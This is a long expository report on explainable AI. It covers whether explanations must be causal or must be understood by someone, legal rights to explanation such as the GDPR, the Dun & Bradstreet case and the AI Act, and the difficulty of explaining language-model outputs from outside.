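One model predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where they were treated better. Asthma may have improved their chances under that policy, but only because it led to the extra care. If a hospital used the model to decide who needed intensive care, it could send asthma patients home without the care that had protected them. A correct answer about causes can therefore stop being true when people begin to act on the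 model.

### Changing the prediction without changing the outcome

A real change in a person's circumstances can change a model's prediction without changing the outcome it predicts. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes a hospital that uses a model to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops has fewer symptoms, so the model may approve their entry, but they are still infected. König and colleagues call a changed prediction "acceptance" and a changed outcome "improvement".

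Researchers compared three kinds of advice on four simulated datasets: ordinary counterfactuals, Karimi and colleagues' causal recourse, and a new method that recommends only actions likely to improve the outcome. In the three datasets where the prediction could be changed without improving the outcome, the two older methods almost never led to improvement. For example, when the model predicted programming skill, their only advice to applicants was to polish their profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, by steps such as making more contributions. The new method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

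The new advice took more effort to follow, but it was more durable. When König and colleagues trained other models on the same data, those models usually rejected people who had followed the older advice, while acceptance rates for people who had followed the new advice hardly changed. This matters because companies often retrain their models. However, the simulations gave the new method correct causal knowledge, which a real lender or employer rarely has. The method needs either a full structural causal model, or a causal graph and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes.

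König and colleagues don't think advice of this kind can replace explanations of the model. Suppose an event's organizers refuse someone entry because a model associates their country of origin with a high risk of Covid. Getting vaccinated might reduce their risk, but advice to do so wouldn't help them contest the decision. They would need to know that the model would have predicted a lower risk if it had been given a different country. This is true of the model even if country of origin has no effect on infection.

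## Whether an explanation has to be causal

If a model turns a visitor away because of their country of origin, the visitor can understand the decision without knowing what causes infection. Many philosophers and computer scientists still think that an explanation has to be causal in some sense, and their best-known argument uses the example of a flagpole.

### The flagpole and its shadow

Suppose a flagpole is 6 metres tall and the sun is about 37° above the horizon. Since light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is 8 metres long. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's position. Both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions for an explanation, but only the first is an explanation, since the shadow's length isn't the reason the pole is 6 metres tall.

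The argument from this example, which the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger made famous, has two premises:

1. Some deductions from true laws explain their conclusions, while the reverse deductions do not.
2. The difference is that the pole's height causes the shadow's length, and not the other way round.

These premises don't show that every explanation must cite causes. Causes may settle the direction of explanation in cases like this one, while other explanations work differently. Philosophers also disagree about what gives causation its direction. James Woodward argues that it rests on facts about statistical independence. For example, the height of a pole doesn't vary with the position of the sun, but the length of its shadow does. *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes* (Elliott and Lange, 2021) is a response to his view.

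The loan model has the same asymmetry. It approves the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has a job, a clean record and no home. We can deduce the approval from her features, and we can deduce her clean record from the approval, because the model never approves anyone with a bad record. But her clean record explains the approval, and the approval doesn't explain her clean record. A statement of how outputs relate to inputs therefore needs a direction to explain anything.

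### Whether a function has causes in it

The formula *P* × max(*J*, *H*) doesn't obviously have a direction. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that machine-learning models are mathematical objects, so strictly speaking they contain no causes. Running a model on a computer involves causes and effects, but the model is the specification the computer is supposed to follow, and a faulty computer might not follow it.

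On this view, outputs still depend on inputs, because a different input could have given a different output. But the dependence seems to run both ways. Some philosophers reply that an output rarely determines the input. The loan model approves three different inputs, so we can't tell from an approval which one it received. Buijsman objects that counterfactual tools find a single nearest input for any output we choose. The nearest approved input to (1, 0, 0) is (1, 1, 0), so we could say that if the model had approved this applicant, her record would have been clean.

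Buijsman says the missing direction comes from the order of the calculation. Any computer running the model must have the inputs before it can calculate the output, and overwriting the output at the end would not change the inputs. This answer is convincing, but the direction then comes from the causal processes in the computers that run the model, so it matters little whether we say that the function itself contains causes.

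### What would change under intervention

Woodward's theory bases explanation on this kind of dependence. On this theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, *C* causes *E* if some possible intervention on *C* that affects *E* only through *C* would change *E* or its probability. Lengthening the pole makes the shadow grow, but lengthening the shadow by making the ground slope away leaves the pole 6 metres tall.

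To explain why a variable *Y* has the value *y*, we need a generalisation that relates *Y* to another variable *X*, and a statement that *X* has the value *x*. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, quotes Woodward's three conditions, which are roughly these:

1. The explanation and the statement that *Y* = *y* are at least approximately true.
2. According to the generalisation, *Y* would be *y* if an intervention set *X* to *x*.
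3. Some intervention would change *X* to another value *x*′, and the generalisation correctly gives the different value that *Y* would then have.

The refused applicant (1, 0, 1) has a job, a bad record and a home. The explanation "The model refuses everyone with a bad record" satisfied Hempel and Oppenheim's account, but it fails Woodward's third condition because it leaves open what happens to people with clean records. "Among people with a job or a home, the model approves exactly those with a clean record" meets all three of his conditions. Her home does not explain her refusal, because the model would also have refused her without one. Woodward's theory therefore includes the test of relevance that the deductive account lacked.

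Woodward also ranks explanations by how many questions we can use them to answer about what would have happened if things had been different. This helps show why we can't explain a law by joining it to an unrelated one, a problem that Hempel and Oppenheim left open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we add Galileo's law of falling bodies to Boyle's law, we learn nothing more about what the pressure of a gas depends on. We can answer every what-if question about the three inputs with either the full loan table or the formula, so both rank very high, and the ranking can't explain why the formula seems the better explanation.

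Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, applies Woodward's conditions to a model that unexpectedly diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Suppose we enter Jack's data again with a lower heart rate and the model no longer gives the diagnosis. Watson concludes that Jack's heart rate is causally responsible for the original prediction, and that all successful answers to why a model made a prediction are causal in this sense. If so, two queries are enough to meet the causal requirement, even though they don't show whether heart rate has anything to do with the disease.

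On many philosophical accounts that focus on mechanisms, a correct statement of cause and effect is not detailed enough to be a causal explanation. A clinical trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how the drug works. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability partly by its search for causal-mechanistic explanations of neural networks. Queries can't provide these, because very different mechanisms can compute the same function. But the trial still explains why more of the treated patients recovered, and a query can explain a refusal in the same way.

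### Explanations as guides to action

Sander Beckers argues in *Causal Explanations and XAI* that an explanation must be causal if it is to guide action. People often want explanations so that they can act on them. Changing one thing in the world may change others, so we need a causal model of the relevant part of the world to predict what an action will do.

The lender in the recourse example adds an applicant's salary to five times their savings and requires a total of $225,000. Savings are 30% of salary plus an initial deposit. Anyone with more than $1 million in savings also rents a safety deposit box. A model trained to predict the lender's decisions may learn to predict a loan for anyone with a box, because everyone who has one gets a loan. If an applicant rented a box to get a loan, the model's prediction would change, but the lender's decision would not.

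Beckers defines three ways in which setting some variables to particular values can be sufficient for an outcome:

- *Weakly* sufficient: the outcome follows if we set these values and leave everything else alone.
- *Directly* sufficient: the outcome follows whatever values anyone gives to the other variables.
- *Strongly* sufficient along a set of variables *N*: the values guarantee the outcome by fixing everything in *N*, provided that nobody interferes with *N*. Other variables may take any values.

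Suppose an applicant has a salary of $50,000 and made an initial deposit of $25,000. Her savings are then $40,000 and her total is $250,000, so the lender approves her. Her salary and deposit are weakly sufficient for approval. But if the lender tells her only that they are enough, she may spend $20,000 of her savings, and her total will drop to $150,000, below the $225,000 threshold. Savings of $45,001 would instead be directly sufficient, because five times that amount exceeds the threshold whatever she earns.

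A *sufficient explanation* therefore consists of values that are strongly sufficient for the outcome and the set *N* that nobody may interfere with. In this example, the lender should say that her salary and deposit are enough as long as she doesn't change her savings.

A *counterfactual explanation* compares the actual value *x* of some variable with an alternative *x*′, while other variables *W* keep their actual values. *x* and *W* together must be sufficient for the actual outcome, and *x*′ and *W* for a different one, with the same *N* in both cases. For the applicant who earned $75,000 and had $25,000 in the bank, the explanation is that she earned $75,000 rather than $85,000. Here *W* is her initial deposit, which stays at $2,500, and her savings are assumed to still depend on her salary.

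A sufficient explanation can still be a bad guide to action. If a short circuit starts a fire and the sprinklers put it out, the fire and the working sprinklers together guarantee that the building survives, but starting a fire does nothing to protect a building. Beckers therefore defines an *actual cause* as a part of a minimal sufficient explanation that cannot take a different value without making the explanation worse. The fire fails this test because having no fire would also have guaranteed the building's survival, without relying on the sprinklers.

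These definitions make clear what advice has to include, but the argument doesn't cover all explanations. Someone who wants to contest a decision, or to find out whether a model uses race, is asking about the model as it is. Beckers accepts that feature attributions and other "purely associational measures" are appropriate for this. The label doesn't quite fit marginal SHAP scores, which describe what happens when we set a program's inputs. Some useful actions also don't change a person's circumstances. For example, if the lender's file wrongly shows a bad payment record, the applicant can ask the lender to correct it.

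Beckers also proves that the three kinds of sufficiency coincide if no input causes another. The corresponding kinds of counterfactual then coincide too. People's circumstances rarely meet this condition, but the values we type into a program do, because changing one doesn't change the others. Ordinary sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are therefore adequate causal explanations when the question is about the program itself.

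### Is the true causal model necessary?

Karimi (2026), in *Position*, makes a more ambitious claim, which is that explainable AI is "causality in disguise". Karimi, who was also the lead author of the work on recourse, sorts the field's aims into six questions:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. What underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model transform inputs into outputs?
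4. How do the model's internal mechanisms function?
5. Why does the model make a specific decision for a given input?
6. Why would the decision differ if the input had been different?

An answer is "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true structural causal model, *M*, predicts. The first theorem is that full access to *M* is enough to answer all six questions, assuming no causal loops, no unmeasured common causes and well-defined background factors. This follows almost directly from the definition, because *M* determines every observation, intervention and counterfactual.

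According to the second theorem, *M* is also necessary. Any model *M*′ that differs from *M* in an equation or in the distribution of the background factors gives a wrong or incomplete answer to at least one of the six questions. Karimi assumes for this that, for any two different models in the class under consideration, at least one question has different answers.

The result follows directly from this assumption. If *M*′ differs from *M*, then by assumption they disagree on some question. *M* is right by definition, so *M*′ is wrong. The theorem only replaces "different" with "wrong", and its conclusion depends on whether the assumption is true.

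Karimi defends the assumption for models that fit the same observations but differ in the direction of an arrow. We can distinguish these by intervening, since setting *X* changes *Y* if *X* causes *Y*, but not if *Y* causes *X*. But two models can also have the same arrows and different equations. Let *X* and *Y* each be 0 or 1, and suppose a hidden fair coin decides whether *Y* copies *X* or reverses it. The two models differ only in whether heads or tails means "copy". They give the same results for everything we could observe, every intervention on *X*, and every counterfactual we could work out from an observed *X* and *Y*. If the six questions concern only *X* and *Y*, the assumption is false for this pair. If the question about underlying factors also asks for the equations and the meaning of heads, the assumption holds, but only because we have asked for the model itself.

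Even with the assumption, the theorem concerns complete answers to all six questions together. A lender with a mistaken theory of how people save can still correctly say that its model would have approved applicant (1, 0, 1) if we had entered a clean record.

It is also unclear what *M* is a model of. Karimi assigns questions about the data to a causal model of the world, and questions about the network's workings to a causal model of the network. But the theorems refer to a single true model of the process that generated the data. In the proof, Karimi warns that a hidden common cause could make inputs and outputs look related. This could mislead someone who has only past records, but not someone who can choose the network's inputs. Tull and colleagues call it crucial to separate the causal structure that a network produces from that of the phenomenon it models.

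The same ambiguity affects Karimi's criticism of LIME. LIME varies inputs independently, which creates unrealistic cases, and Karimi objects that it captures the model's arbitrary behaviour on these cases instead of the true causal mechanism. But that behaviour is part of what the network does when we set its inputs, even if we learn nothing about the world from it.

We could combine the world and the network into one large causal model, in which the world produces the inputs and the network turns them into an output. Anyone who has the weights already has the network's part. If having the true causal model were enough for an explanation, a printout of the weights would explain all the network's decisions. Karimi rejects the idea that it is enough, and says that even a perfect causal model of pixels would be unhelpful until somebody translated it into concepts that people use. So the theorem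 is about having the information needed for correct answers, which is less than having an explanation.

Karimi denies that the theorems are a tautology and says that they define an ideal. Karimi compares this ideal to the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes as few errors as any classifier could. Researchers rarely have that classifier, but they can try to approximate it. This is a reasonable use for a definition, but it doesn't establish necessity in the usual sense. An explanation can be correct without coming from a complete causal model, just as a classifier can be useful without being optimal.

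### Explanations that cite no causes

Some explanations seem to depend on mathematics rather than causes. Lange defends explanations of this kind in *Because Without Cause*. One of his examples is a mother who can't divide 23 strawberries evenly among three children, because 23 is not divisible by three.

Another standard example is the city of Königsberg, where nobody could take a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. On such a walk, you leave each part of the city as often as you enter it, except perhaps where you start and finish. At most two parts can therefore have an odd number of bridges, but in Königsberg all four did. The philosopher Michael Strevens replies that the mathematics represents facts about causes, since the layout of the bridges limits where a walker can go. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that this reply works for the strawberries,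 where no structure seems to influence a causal process.

We can explain an output of the loan model in a similar way. The model refuses the applicant (1, 0, 1) because *P* is 0, and zero times anything is zero. We could have entered a different *P*, just as the city could have built another bridge, but the step from the inputs to the result is arithmetic. Woodward counts such cases as non-causal. Even so, the explanation tells us what would have happened with a different input, so it does the same job as a causal one. (The formula alone doesn't explain why the applicant received a letter of refusal. For that, the lender's computer also had to run this formula and run it correctly.)

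Mathematics can also explain why no model could have behaved otherwise. Buijsman discusses a theorem about three definitions of fairness. Suppose 50% of one group would repay a loan and 20% of another would. In both groups, a model approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't, so it approves 45% of the first group (0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 10%) and 24% of the second (0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10%). Unless the model approves people who would repay and people who wouldn't equally often, the lender can equalise the groups' approval rates only by treating at least one of these kinds of people differently in the two groups. This explains why retraining can't remove the conflict, though it doesn't explain why the model refused any particular person.

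*Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019) argues that a full account of an algorithm's decision must also include facts about what is optimal. If a lender earns $1,000 on a repaid loan and loses $5,000 on a default, it should approve people whose chance of repaying is above 5/6, because the expected profit is positive only above that point. This explains the threshold well, but not why the lender wanted to maximise profit, which may well have a causal explanation.

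### Spotting patterns and ordinary reasoning

Karimi concedes that correlations may be enough when the goal is to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. A regulator who finds approval rates of 45% and 24% has a reason to investigate, whatever caused the difference. This shows that non-causal information can be useful, but not that it explains anything, since the regulator still has to find out why the rates differ.

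Karimi also discusses the objection that people reason about objects and forces, not with structural equations. They wonder how things would have gone without a certain object, or if a reasonable person had behaved otherwise. Such questions are hard to express as changes to a fixed list of variables. For instance, to ask whether an image classifier would have output "wolf" without the snow, we have to decide what replaces the snow, and the output might differ between grass and bare rock. This is a problem for structural equations as a format, but the explanations people want are still causal, because these questions ask what would have happened if something had been different.

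### Are non-causal explanations dishonest?

In *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) consider non-causal explanations "of dubious honesty to end-users". Examples include feature maps, which highlight parts of an input that are correlated with the output. Experts can use these for debugging, but a company could also use them to persuade critics to trust an untrustworthy system. A causal explanation, by contrast, helps users understand how the inputs they choose affect the outputs.

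Their definition of honesty doesn't support such a general conclusion. They call information honest if it is true, as comprehensive as necessary, and free of any intent to deceive. "People with your postcode repay less often than average, but our model doesn't use postcodes" could meet all three conditions without citing a cause of the decision. A causal statement can also mislead. A model might have approved an applicant if either their income had been higher or their race had been different. If the lender mentions only income, its explanation is true but hides the discrimination.

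Mei and colleagues also point out that models trained on natural data seldom reflect true causal relationships, because they pick up correlations with hidden causes. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about the world from a model, but we can still find out how the model's inputs affect its outputs, which is what Mei and colleagues want users to understand. Their warning is sensible, though, since users are likely to read a highlighted feature as a cause unless told otherwise.

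### Which causal question each argument concerns

The arguments apply differently to the three causal questions: whether setting an input changes the output, whether changing the real thing that the input represents would change the output, and whether that real thing causes the predicted outcome.

| Argument | What it bears on |
|---|---|
| The flagpole | Setting an input: the input explains the output, and not the reverse |
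| Woodward's theory | Any of the three questions, depending on what *X* and *Y* stand for |
| Beckers's argument from action | Changing something in the world, and its effect on the output or on the outcome |
| Karimi's theorems | All three questions together, so they don't show that each answer needs a causal model of the world |
| Mathematical explanations | Setting an input, if they use the model's formula; none of the three, if they show what no model could do |
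| Correlations that reveal bias | None of the three, though they can show which one to ask |
| Ordinary reasoning | How to express all three, and whether structural equations are the right format |
| Honesty to users | The risk that users take an answer about the model's inputs for an answer about the world |

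## Whether an explanation has to be understood by someone

A lender could respond to a refused applicant by sending her its neural network's weights and the rules for combining them. All of this information would be true, and the refusal would follow from it, but nobody could learn why the model refused her just by reading it. Some philosophers would say the lender had explained the decision badly, and others would say it hadn't explained the decision at all.

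### Complexity and four kinds of explanation

Erasmus and colleagues call their claim that complexity never makes a thing less explainable the indefeasibility thesis, and they argue for it separately for four kinds of explanation:

1. A deductive explanation remains a deduction, however many premises it has.
2. In a statistical explanation, further relevant facts may change the probability of the event, but the reasoning is of the same kind.
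3. A causal-mechanical explanation, an idea of Wesley Salmon's, describes the processes and interactions that led to an event. For example, noise cancellation happens when a sound wave meets its inverse. A finer description of the waves is harder to follow, but it still describes causes.
4. A mechanistic explanation describes parts and what they do, such as the molecules that build a protein in a cell. A mechanism with more parts is still a mechanism.

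The argument is weakest for statistical explanations. Say the loan model approved the applicant (1, 1, 0), who has a job and a clean record but no home, and all eight inputs are equally common. Her clean record makes approval 75% likely. If we add that she has no home, the probability drops to 50%, so we no longer have any reason to expect approval. Erasmus and colleagues say that such a change only makes an explanation less successful. But they also say that if a gene made breast cancer less probable than it actually does, it could not explain why a patient with the gene has the disease. So an extra fact can make a particular statistical explanation fail. The approval can still be explained, though, because adding that the applicant has a job raises the probability to 100%.

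Erasmus and colleagues think that complexity can keep people from understanding an explanation without making it any less an explanation. Understanding depends partly on the person, so an engineer may understand an explanation that means nothing to a radiologist or a patient. Erasmus and colleagues draw on philosophers who think that understanding something requires having an explanation of it and also meeting a further condition, such as "grasping" the explanation. On this view, people can have explanations they don't understand, but only if they can have an explanation without meeting the further condition, which opponents of Erasmus and colleagues deny.

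Suppose a lender sends a rejected loan applicant a letter that says "The model refuses everyone with a bad payment record, and you have one" in a language she can't read. After a friend translates it, she understands her refusal. The friend has added nothing about the model, so the letter seems to have contained the explanation before it was translated. If the lender had sent a printout of the model's weights instead, a translator couldn't have helped her without first discovering a pattern that isn't written in the printout. This suggests that the person who receives an explanation need not understand it, but that somebody should be able to.

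If Erasmus and colleagues are right, every neural network is explainable, even if no external technique exists that could make sense of it. The word would then no longer distinguish some models from others. They use "interpretability" to draw that distinction. To interpret an explanation, in their sense, is to turn it into another that is easier to understand. For example, if we consider only home owners, the formula *P* × max(*J*, *H*) reduces to *P*, which is simpler and still exact. They regard LIME and SHAP as methods of interpretation. (Elsewhere in this report, "interpretability" means how far people can follow a model's own workings without a tool.)

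This describes a developer who has the weights and wants something more readable. It fits outsiders less well, because someone who can only query a model has no deduction from its weights to simplify, so an external technique gives them their first explanation.

### Explanations for an audience

Merry and colleagues include an audience and a purpose in their definition of an explanation. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make understanding part of explainability itself, which they summarise as

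Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge).

"Transparency" means information about the model. Either the recipient or whoever gives the explanation then reasons about this information in light of what the recipient already knows, which should lead to understanding.

The main example is a decision tree. People can follow a drawing of a small tree if they know how to read it and what the features mean. A drawing of a very large tree is just as complete, but many people can't reason about it. An algorithm can then search the tree for a similar case with a different prediction and report only the difference. This makes the prediction explainable again without changing the tree. On this view, external techniques matter because they do reasoning that people can't do themselves.

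Even a small decision tree can mislead a reader without the right background. Sokol and Flach cite research in which people without technical expertise thought the feature at the top of a tree was the most important. We can draw the loan model as a tree that first checks whether the applicant owns a home. For home owners, it then checks only the payment record. For everyone else, it checks whether they have a job and, if they do, their payment record. This tree always gives the right output, but a reader could easily conclude that home ownership matters most, although a clean record raises the average approval rate three times as much as owning a home does.

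How much understanding people need depends on what they want to do. Sokol and Flach compare someone who knows that a switch turns on a lamp with someone who knows how the circuit works. The first person can operate the lamp, and the second can also apply the knowledge to other circuits. External techniques mostly provide the first kind of knowledge about a model. That may be enough for a loan applicant, but an engineer who has to repair the model will need more.

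On this account, a model is explainable *to* certain people *for* a certain purpose. The same model could be explainable to a bank's analysts but not to its customers, which seems reasonable, since the customers may need a different technique. But whether an explanation is true, such as the claim that the model refuses everyone with a bad record, doesn't depend on who reads it.

### Giving up on explanation

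Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, proposes that the field stop talking about explanation and aim for understanding instead. The chapter is a reply to Erasmus and colleagues. Páez argues that their thesis is trivial if an explanation is whatever actually produced a prediction, whether or not anybody knows what that was. If an explanation is a true description that someone can give, Páez thinks the thesis is false for deep neural networks, for several reasons:

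- A list of weights is a collection of particular facts, and Hempel required laws to be general.
- Nobody can verify the weights in a network's hidden layers, so nobody can know that the description is true.
- A statistical account of a network's accuracy tells us only that the network is reliable. It doesn't tell us how it reached a particular prediction.
- Talk of signals passing between artificial neurons is only an analogy, because a network is a mathematical object.

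The point about verification is wrong for anyone who has the model, because they can read the weights in its file. Páez supports the point by noting that many different settings of the weights could predict equally well, but this only means that we can't work out the weights from the training data. The point about laws is also doubtful. A list of weights describes only one model, but it determines the output for every possible input, including those nobody has tried, so it is more than a summary of past cases. Páez is right about the statistical account.

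Independently of these objections, Páez proposes treating understanding as an ability, drawing on the philosophers Henk de Regt, Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski. People understand a model if they can use what they know about it, for example to predict its output in new cases, say what would change the output, or repair the model. Even gaming the system can be a sign of understanding. Researchers can test such abilities, whereas people may feel they understand a model when they don't.

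Páez also thinks an aid to understanding need not be true. A surrogate model can be "true enough" if it captures the similarities that matter to the user. We can see why this is appealing by testing what the refused applicant (1, 0, 1) could predict about the loan model. Suppose she uses what the lender tells her and tosses a coin for any input it leaves open.

| What the lender tells her | Is it true? | Outputs she predicts correctly, on average |
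|---|---|---|
| "The model refused you" | Yes | 4.5 of 8 |
| "With a clean record, it would have approved you" | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| "It approves everyone with a clean record and nobody else" | No | 7 of 8 |
| "It approves people who have a clean record and either a job or a home" | Yes | 8 of 8 |

The false rule helps her more than the true counterfactual does, although she might guess the rule from the counterfactual and then also get seven right. But the rule would mislead the applicant (0, 1, 0), the only one it gets wrong, so an average over all inputs may be the wrong measure of an explanation. Truth also still matters, since we can only score her predictions by comparing them with the model's actual outputs.

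Under Páez's proposal, a model would count as "understandable" when external techniques enable its users to succeed at their tasks. A complete printout of the weights would make the model understandable to almost no one by this standard, but a slightly inaccurate rule could be enough.

### Testing what people can do

Many researchers don't test their explanations with users. Páez cites a 2021 survey by Keane and colleagues in which only 36 of 117 papers (31%) that evaluated counterfactual explanations included a user study.

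The studies Páez reports are not very encouraging. In an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021), participants received advice from a system and had to identify the factor that decided it and predict what the system would advise in new situations. Participants who saw counterfactuals did no better at either task than those who saw no explanation. Participants who saw rules were better at identifying the deciding factor, but not at predicting new advice. Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) found that heatmaps highlighting the important parts of an image gave people very limited help in predicting a network's output for new images.

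These results suggest that correct information about one decision often doesn't teach people how a model behaves in general. Páez takes them as a reason to prefer surrogate models of the whole system, such as short lists of rules or small decision trees. But in van der Waa and colleagues' experiment, rules didn't improve people's predictions either, and prediction is one of the abilities Páez uses to judge understanding. A 2009 study that Páez also cites, however, found that decision rules produced better understanding and more trust than counterfactuals.

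One of Páez's examples of a good surrogate is a short list of if-then rules for predicting strokes, but it predicts strokes directly rather than imitating another model's outputs. Doctors can use the list as easily as existing medical scores, and in one comparison it predicted about as well as a more complicated type of model. However, a doctor who can use it understands only the list, because there is no black box that it explains.

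An explanation that fails at one task can still work for another. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment with huskies and wolves, LIME's explanations led many participants to suspect that the classifier relied on snow. The experiment didn't test whether participants could predict the classifier's answers for new images.

### What a phone company owes a customer

Lawyers face a similar problem when someone has a legal right to an explanation. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what this required in the case of the woman refused a €10-a-month phone contract.

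Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score showing very good credit standing, although the assessment behind the refusal had rated her as not creditworthy. The company's explanation was short and easy to follow, but the Austrian court hearing the case saw clear signs that it was untrue.

An expert appointed by that court thought the company should disclose much more:

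- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given the customer for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union instead started from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they can understand the reasons for it. The Court concluded that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, even if the process is complex, and that the person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. Neither a bare algorithm nor a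 detailed description of every step is acceptable. But for a credit profile, it could be enough to state how far different data would have changed the result.

The judgment contains parts of all three views. Like Sokol and Flach, the Court considered the audience and the purpose, but the standard is what the customer *can* understand, so the company need not prove that she did. The words "actually applied" also require the explanation to be true. A rule that was right about seven applicants in eight would not describe the procedure the lender actually applied, however useful it was. The Court didn't directly contradict Erasmus and colleagues, because it said only that a formula isn't a *sufficiently* concise and intelligible explanation, which leaves open whether it is an explanation of some other sort.

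A counterfactual alone may not always meet the Court's standard. If the lender tells the applicant (1, 0, 1) only that a clean record would have led to approval, she won't know that the model also considered her job and home. A better letter would say, "We used your job, your payment record and your home. A clean record would have changed the result, but a change to your job or home alone would not." This is still short but shows her which data to check for mistakes. Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* also suggests that counterfactual methods might suit the Court's approach.

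The customer may understand such a letter without being able to check it. Metikoš, in *Dun & Bradstreet*, calls the judgment a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest automated decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and introduces a burdensome procedure for balancing their interests against trade secrets. The expert's longer list would have made checking easier. But the customer did benefit from the Court's requirement that the company explain any difference between the result of "equal weighting" and the assessment that led to the refusal.

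### Which rights apply now

Two newer EU laws, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive (Article 18(8)) and the AI Act (Article 86), also give people a right to an explanation.

| Law | What it entitles people to | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An account of the procedure and principles actually applied in a fully automated decision | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A clear and comprehensible explanation of a credit assessment that involved automated processing of personal data | The directive, as adopted, set 20 November 2026 as the date from which member states must apply their national rules |
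| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements | Postponed in practice to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the practical reach of Article 86 depends on the timetable for high-risk AI systems, which the EU postponed in July 2026. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, asks what Article 86 adds now that the Court has found a right to an explanation of specific automated decisions in the GDPR. Part of the answer is that Article 86 also covers decisions a human makes based on an AI system's output. If a loan officer refuses an applicant after seeing her score, explaining only the score would leave out the officer's part in the decision.

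The United States has no general right of this kind, but its credit rules require lenders to give specific reasons for an unfavourable decision. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recounts, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said in 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not avoid this duty by saying its model was too complex. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions from January 2027.

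It is hard to say which tools would satisfy such laws. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) ranks methods by comparing their properties with those the AI Act requires. It leaves out how to present the results, because legal requirements typically concern content and a reasonable level of clarity, while good presentation varies between cultures and organisations. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) studies what legal experts expect from explanations under the GDPR, and its recommendations cover presentation and the recipient. This is closer to the Court's approach, since a customer may understand one letter but not another with the same content.

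### Reasons without a human decision maker

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations given to the people affected by a decision can do what the law expects, even if those people find the explanations easy to understand. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve decisions, to let people challenge them, to respect people as autonomous agents, and to strengthen the decision maker's authority.

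Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that reasons serve the first purpose by influencing the decision maker. A judge who must write down her reasons may think more slowly and carefully, and may avoid a decision she couldn't defend. A model's output is the same whether or not a tool will later explain it. They conclude that explanations of AI systems are well suited only to the fourth purpose. Such explanations may lead people to accept decisions, which is dangerous if the explanations are unreliable or manipulative.

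The argument leaves out the people who build and choose the model. If a lender knows it will have to explain refusals, it may remove a feature it would be embarrassed to mention. People can also use explanations to challenge decisions. In the Austrian case, the company's account of the score didn't fit the refusal, which gave the customer a reason to ask for more information.

Still, the reasons people expect from a court usually justify the decision as well as explain it. "The model refuses everyone with a bad payment record" explains a refusal, but to justify it, the lender would need evidence that people with bad records are less likely to repay and an argument that it is fair to refuse them all. An applicant could understand the explanation and still have good grounds to object.

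## What inputs and outputs can show about language models

A lender can list in advance the features its model uses, but nobody has such a list for a language model, which takes a text and returns another text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by computing a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. We can still treat the whole system as a function *f* and query it from outside, but its inputs and outputs are harder to define because they are text.

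### Why text is a hard case

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, to compare two candidates for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man, highly intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and had excellent problem-solving skills. The features of this input could be its tokens, its sentences, or ideas such as the candidates' ages and genders. Although the model receives tokens, a rejected candidate would want to know how the ideas affected its choice.

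Tokens also make the number of possible inputs enormous. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ texts of only 20 tokens, and nearly all of them are gibberish.

Single words rarely matter alone. The nursing question mentions a "woman" and its next sentence begins with "She", so if we delete either word, the other still indicates her gender. A tool that removed one word at a time could measure no effect from either, even if the answer depended heavily on gender. Similarly, the loan applicant (1, 1, 1) could lose either her job or her home and still get the loan, but not if she lost both.

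The model's answers to the same question can also vary. In 100 runs of the nursing question, GPT-3.5 chose the woman 74% of the time. We therefore want to explain a probability, which an outsider has to estimate. With 100 runs, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. To measure the difference between two versions of a question to within five points, we might need about 770 answers to each.

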